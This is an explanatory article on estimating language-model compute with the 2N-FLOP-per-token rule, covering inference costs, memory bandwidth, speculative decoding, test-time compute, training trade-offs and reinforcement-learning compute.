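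So DeepSeek's model costs 1.7 times as much as Llama, while the rule predicts that it would cost about half as much. The gap is smaller than Erdil's factor of four, probably in part because eight ninths of the tokens are prompt tokens, where DeepSeek's lower N is an advantage.

On newer hardware, R1 overtakes Llama in tokens per second per chip. Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 chips closely enough to serve one very large batch, and SemiAnalysis measured 7,073 tokens per second per chip for R1 on them, at 37 per user. Llama reached 6,519 on the similar B200 chip, at 38 per user, and SemiAnalysis puts both at $0.07. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* includes a faster R1 configuration that reaches 11,532 tokens per second per chip at 93 per user, well ahead of Llama. Some of that lead may come from newer software, since the latest Llama run in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for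 Llama 3.3 70B* dates from October 2025.

The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, so comparing them shows how much memory matters. The H200 reads memory about 1.5 times as fast and holds 1.8 times as much. At 38 tokens per second per user, Llama generates 1.8 times as many tokens per second per chip on the H200. The difference is much larger for R1 at 50 tokens per second per user, which generates 74 tokens per second per chip on the H100 (SemiAnalysis, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*) and 982 on the H200 (SemiAnalysis, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*). Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for R1's weights even at 8 bits per weight.

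The H200 page also shows that generating tokens faster costs more. R1 costs $0.24 per million tokens at 30 tokens per second per user, $0.34 at 50, $0.52 at 75 and $1.36 at 100, even though the model, chip and N stay the same. These prices are higher than the $0.17 on the comparison page, so SemiAnalysis' figures for R1 aren't fully consistent, but using the higher prices would only widen Llama's lead on this chip.

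### More arithmetic, faster answers

If the arithmetic units are idle while weights arrive, a provider can use them to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model quickly proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, reading its weights once. The algorithm accepts a proposed token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger than q, where p and q are the probabilities the large and small models gave that token. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the remaining proposals. The output has exactly the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

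Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model proposes four tokens at a time to Llama 3 70B, which accepts each with probability 0.8, within the range of 0.7 to 0.9 that Erdil found for pairs of Llama models. By Finn's formula in *The economics of speculative decoding*, one pass yields (1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 3.4 tokens on average, including one that the large model adds itself. The large model processes five tokens per pass and the small one four, so each finished token takes 227 billion FLOP instead of 140 billion, an increase of 62%. For a single user, the weights read per token fall from 140 gigabytes to 61, so the answer arrives more than twice as fast if communication adds no time. In Erdil's full model, the gain for Llama 3 70B is smaller, from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost.

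Newer designs leave less idle arithmetic for speculative decoding to use. In a mixture-of-experts model with few requests, each proposed token tends to need experts that the chip hasn't read yet. Finn calculates that for DeepSeek-V4-Flash this effect fades only beyond about 43 tokens per step, and that with some small batches it is better not to speculate. Compressed attention also reduces the benefit, because it does so much arithmetic per byte of cache that even one extra token can make arithmetic the bottleneck. DeepSeek still considers speculative decoding worthwhile. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists a module for it in the August 2026 version of that model.

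### Where the rule works well

A single 1,000-token prompt exceeds a dense model's critical batch size because the model processes all its tokens in one pass. Arithmetic then determines how long processing takes, and 2N is a good guide to that time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the times for Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 millisecond, of which 2N accounts for 0.7 and attention for most of the rest. Reading all the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds, but one read serves the whole batch of prompts. For generated tokens, reading from memory takes longer than arithmetic at every batch size.

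This is one reason providers charge less for prompt tokens than for generated ones. Erdil estimates that utilisation is three to five times higher for prompts than for generation at practical speeds. In the LMSYS test the ratio was 2.3, with each server processing 52,300 prompt tokens per second. Providers can also process one user's prompt while generating tokens for another, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

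The rule suits any task where the text already exists. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses it to estimate the cost of checking a company's reports about its AI use, for example under an international agreement. An inspector would pick random records of model outputs and recompute them. Because the text already exists, the inspector can process its tokens in parallel instead of one after another.

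If the company misreports one record in a thousand, a sample of 3,200 sequences has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. For sequences of 6,000 tokens and a model with 100 billion active parameters, the estimate is 2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000, or 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Three current server processors could do this arithmetic in a day, without any AI chips. Reproducing an AI chip's exact rounding in software would multiply the work by at least ten, so about 30 processors is more realistic.

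The calculation leaves out attention, which at this length would add about 4% for a model shaped like GPT-3 and 16% for one shaped like DeepSeek-V3. Both additions are negligible compared with the tenfold allowance for emulation.

### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish N for their leading models, and outsiders don't know the utilisation either. Epoch AI's capacity estimate shows how much depends on these two numbers. Epoch estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 for requests with 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 generated ones. With 128,000 prompt tokens, the estimate falls to 0.5 billion.

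The 2N rule alone can reproduce the first figure. Together the chips can do 4.2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 4 bits. Each generated token comes with eight prompt tokens, so it takes 9 × 2N, or 576 billion FLOP. At 27% utilisation, that gives 20 billion tokens per second. The second figure requires only 10% utilisation, because attention accounts for much more of the work.

For a closed model, outsiders have to estimate N from indirect evidence such as prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, costs $30 per million generated tokens, 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6 at $4. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin and that Kimi's developer sells close to cost. If cost were proportional to N, GPT-5.5 would then have about 120 billion active parameters. It would have 48 billion if OpenAI's margin were 80%, and 192 billion if it were 20%. But cost is not reliably proportional to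 N, as the comparison of Llama and DeepSeek shows.

The table shows how many tokens per second the same chips can generate for these three values of N. The higher utilisation, 65% of peak speed, is the value Epoch AI fitted to benchmarks for steps limited by arithmetic. The lower, 20%, is close to what the LMSYS speeds imply for the same mix of prompt and generated tokens.

| Active parameters | 65% utilisation | 20% utilisation |
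|---|---|---|
| 48 billion | 32 billion | 10 billion |
| 120 billion | 13 billion | 4 billion |
| 192 billion | 8 billion | 2.4 billion |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 13. Epoch AI estimates demand at 0.2 to 4 billion tokens per second, so the chips have ample capacity under some of these guesses and could fall short under others.

Energy estimates need the same two numbers. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at peak speed a 65-billion-parameter model would use 0.09 joules per token. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes judging AI systems by their energy per token, lists about 3.5 joules for models of this size on H100s at a batch size of 8. That is one thirty-eighth of the critical batch size, and 38 × 0.09 is about 3.5. The calculation is too rough to expect such a close match, but the result suggests that waiting for memory explains most of the difference between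 the two energy figures. With 4-bit weights, the measured figure falls to 1.2 joules, although 2N is unchanged.

*Position* gives the H100 a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, twice Erdil's figure. It uses Nvidia's higher rating, which applies only to matrices in which half the weights are zero. For the same measured speed, the higher peak gives half the utilisation. Cooling and other overheads add about 56% to the computers' electricity use in an average data centre, and 8% to 9% in the most efficient ones.

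## Using the rule to measure test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, for example by writing out long reasoning or by answering the same question many times. If a model writes k answers of T tokens each, the 2N rule gives

test-time compute = 2N × k × T

An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 16 answers of 5,000 tokens does about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The prompt adds 2N FLOP per token, but only once, because all the answers can share its key-value cache. Choosing the best answer by majority vote adds almost no computation, but using a scoring model as large as the first one doubles the total, because it has to process every answer.

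By this formula, 16 answers of 5,000 tokens take the same compute as one answer of 80,000. In practice the single long answer takes more, because its attention term is 16 times as large as that of the short answers combined. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) accounted for this when comparing the two approaches at equal FLOP. They trained some small models to search step by step in one long text, going back after mistakes, and others to answer directly, with many attempts at each problem. The direct models solved more problems in Countdown, a number puzzle, while the backtracking models did better at Sudoku.

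### Smaller models trained for longer

Adding training gives the computation over a model's lifetime:

lifetime compute = 6N × training tokens + 2N × tokens served

A developer can reach the same quality with a large model or with a smaller one trained on more text. The Chinchilla study looked for the combination that takes the least computation to train, but a smaller model also saves computation on every token it processes once in use, including prompt tokens.

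Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated how much this changes the best choice. They used the Chinchilla formula for a model's prediction error:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ (training tokens)^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to earlier training runs. Sardana and colleagues held the error fixed and searched for the model size and amount of text with the lowest lifetime compute. For a model as good as a Chinchilla-style one with 30 billion parameters, serving 10 trillion tokens, the best choice was 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text. This saves 28% of the FLOP. The training tokens in the table are worked out from those figures:

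| | 30 billion parameters | 13.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.55 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Serving 10 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Total | 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP |

With less demand, the change in model size is small. If a developer wants the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 100 billion tokens, the best size is 6 billion parameters. Because the best size depends on demand, the developer has to forecast demand before training starts.

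The Chinchilla formula came from runs with at most about 100 training tokens per parameter, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Error kept falling as training got longer, but formulas fitted only to ordinary runs overestimated the benefit of very long training, so the real savings may be smaller than calculated. Developers have adopted longer training anyway. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while the Chinchilla study recommended about 20.

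Sardana and colleagues also calculated costs in money, assuming that chips reach 50% utilisation in training and on prompts but only 1% when generating. Training a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and serving 2 trillion tokens with it takes 1.3% more FLOP than using the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than using the cheapest one. The assumed 1% is lower than the 10% to 15% in the LMSYS test and Erdil's model. On identical chips, a generated token would take 17 times as much chip time as a training token if generation ran at 1% utilisation, but only about 1.1 times as much if it ran at 15%.

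### Trading pretraining for test-time compute

We can use the same two terms to decide whether to use computation for a bigger model or for longer thinking. Snell, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S* on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers. They also trained a scoring model to judge each step of a solution and used it to search among partial solutions.

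The researchers sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five difficulty groups by success rate. They chose the best settings for each group and computation budget. On easy questions, revising a single answer worked best, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. With revisions, choosing settings this way matched the accuracy of ordinary repeated sampling using as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty.

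Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, trained on the same number of tokens and answering once. The larger model needs 14 times as much computation for both training and serving. For the same total, the small model can multiply its test-time compute by

14 + 3 × 13 × (training tokens ÷ tokens served)

The 3 is the ratio of 6N to 2N, and "tokens served" means the number without any extra thinking. The three workloads in the study give very different allowances:

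| Tokens served ÷ training tokens | Extra test-time compute for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

When a model serves few tokens, training a smaller one saves enough compute to use much more on each answer. The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and on some hard ones when the workload was low. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, where extra test-time compute hardly helped, and often when the workload was high. The larger model got only one attempt per question, so the results don't show which would do better if both used extra test-time compute.

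*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search method beat a 405-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems. By the 2N rule, the small model can write 405 answers with the compute the large model uses to write one of the same length, not counting the scoring model's compute. The best search method depended on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem.

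Developers now also train models to write long reasoning. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is worth the computation for small models. They had a large model answer the same prompts with and without reasoning, then trained student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended maths, a 3-billion-parameter student with reasoning scored 55.4%, ahead of a 14-billion-parameter student without it (53.6%). But students with reasoning wrote 7 to 15 times as many tokens as students of the same size without it. At equal FLOP, a larger student without reasoning was usually as good or better. Reasoning was more efficient only on open-ended tasks, for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

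### Reinforcement learning

Many developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Each token therefore takes 2N operations to generate and 6N to train on, or 8N in total, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates for GRPO, a widely used method.

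A frozen copy of the original model often processes every token too, to keep the new model from drifting too far, which raises the total to 10N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) puts the total at 12N if the software also runs a separate pass to get the probabilities from before the update. Some methods also train a critic, a second model that predicts the reward, which doubles the training computation according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. A learned reward model adds a forward pass over each answer, but checking a number against an answer key needs almost no computation.

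*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts only 6N per processed token, so published totals for similar runs can differ by a factor of two just because papers count compute differently.

The 8N figure also assumes that the model trains on every token it generates. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains an AI agent with GRPO and discards groups in which every answer receives the same reward, because the model can't learn from them. Generation, including the processing of prompts, used 89% of the FLOP, and training used 11%. At 2N per token for generation and 6N for training, the model processed about 24 tokens for each one it trained on. Under the 8N formula, generation would have been 25% of the total.

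Generation takes up an even larger share of the time than of the FLOP, so *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) accounts for it separately, at a lower utilisation than training. For example, at 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for training, the 2N operations to generate a token would take a third longer than the 6N operations to train on one.

### Equal FLOP with unequal memory reads

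Researchers often compare models of different sizes by giving them the same number of FLOP. *AgentTTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses inference FLOP to set a common budget for models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such comparisons still hold when they also account for reading the key-value cache.

They studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on maths problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In one set of experiments they varied the maximum length of a single answer. In the other they varied the number of answers and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. Their measure of cost converts memory reads into FLOP:

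cost = FLOP + (cache bytes read × FLOP the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte)

The FLOP count includes attention. The formula leaves out reading the weights, because many requests in a large batch share each read. Sadhukhan and colleagues used the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip.

When only FLOP were counted, small models looked efficient, and each size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters was the best choice over some range of compute budgets. With memory reads included, the smallest model was the best choice only where accuracy was close to zero. The 14-billion-parameter model beat those with 4 and 8 billion even at accuracies below 40%. Up to about 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model was more efficient than lengthening or repeating answers, and only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models benefited from answers longer than 10,000 tokens. Choosing models this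 way reduced the resources needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

Small models have large caches for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache, nearly three times the size of its weights. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes. Doubling the length of an answer also quadruples the cache reads.

A second family of models supports this explanation. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of R1, the threshold was 7 billion parameters instead of 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model has an unusually small cache, 1.75 gigabytes per 32,000 tokens, while the 14-billion-parameter model needs 6 gigabytes.

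### Four small answers or one large one

Four answers of 10,000 tokens from Qwen3-8B take the same 2N × k × T as one from Qwen3-32B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers for the smaller model and 64 for the larger, with 8 key-value heads per layer in both. The smaller model therefore stores 288 pairs of keys and values per token and the larger one 512. Each key or value has 128 numbers of two bytes, and a new token has 5,000 earlier answer tokens on average. Leaving out the prompt, this gives:

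| | Four answers from Qwen3-8B | One answer from Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2N × k × T | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Attention | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Cache stored per token | 147 kilobytes | 262 kilobytes |
| Cache read in total | 29.5 terabytes | 13.1 terabytes |
| Arithmetic at an H100's peak speed | 0.8 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Cache reads on an H100 | 8.9 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

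The four small answers require 2.25 times as many bytes of cache reads as the large model's answer (4 × 288 ÷ 512). The two options' FLOP counts remain close even with attention included, so an exact count of the arithmetic would not show this difference. The small model's total time for arithmetic and reads is about twice the large model's. If the small model wrote one answer of 40,000 tokens instead of four of 10,000, it would read nine times as many bytes as the large model.

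### How far the Kinetics result extends

Sadhukhan and colleagues generated real answers to measure accuracy, but calculated the work required instead of timing it. Their formula adds memory reads and arithmetic, although a chip can partly overlap the two. When they repeated the analysis using only the larger of the two, the results were similar, with large models looking slightly better.

The assumption of large batches matters more. With a single user, Qwen3-8B can generate the four answers in the example above in parallel, reading its 16 gigabytes of weights once per step, or 160 terabytes in all. Qwen3-32B reads 640 terabytes of weights for its one answer. With the cache included, the large model reads 3.4 times as much as the small one. The two models read the same amount when about 29 such problems run at once, and beyond that the large model reads less. Sadhukhan and colleagues also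 say that smaller models may suit local use better.

Newer attention designs reduce the cache. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes two model families, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, in which only one layer in four attends to the full context. If this cut the cache reads and attention arithmetic in the example to a quarter, the small model would use about 1.75 times the resources of the large one, rather than twice. Sadhukhan and colleagues found a stronger effect when they simulated sparse attention, which made the models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters efficient over a wider range of budgets. The 14-billion threshold therefore applies to Qwen3 with ordinary attention in large batches, and must be recalculated for other designs.

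### Counting the arithmetic more exactly

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) replaces 2N with a separate count for each architecture that accounts for attention over the context, shared key-value heads, active experts and the output matrix. In the three models with a detailed breakdown, attention over the context rises from about 2% of the FLOP at 512 tokens to 12% at 4,000 and more than half at 32,000, so the correction matters most for models that write long reasoning.

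Prucs and colleagues tested 19 open models on five sets of maths and science questions, with one answer per question. Mixture-of-experts models generally reached the highest accuracy for a given number of FLOP. Small models with long reasoning also did well, and sometimes matched models of 30 billion parameters or more while using less computation. This second result seems to contradict *Kinetics*, but Prucs and colleagues don't count memory reads, so we can't tell from their results whether the small models would also be cheaper to run. The same applies to mixture-of-experts models, because that design doesn't shrink the cache.

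One of the published dimensions for Qwen3-30B-A3B also looks wrong. The model has about 3 billion active parameters, but the listed sizes imply more than 14 billion in the active experts alone. If the calculation used those sizes, it greatly overestimated the model's FLOP, and the true lead of mixture-of-experts models would be larger.

Nearly all the models used more computation on wrong answers than on correct ones, so T has to be a measured average. A limit on answer length is a poor substitute. In the *Kinetics* experiments with repeated answers, the limit was 32,768 tokens, but the average answer had 14,000 to 16,000.

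Time may matter more than FLOP or memory reads to a user waiting for an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one long answer with a majority vote over several shorter ones, using a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. The long answer needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but the vote was up to 1.6 times faster because the model could write its answers in parallel. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Share More, Search Less*, compare methods by the measured time until the last parallel answer is finished, instead of converting from FLOP.
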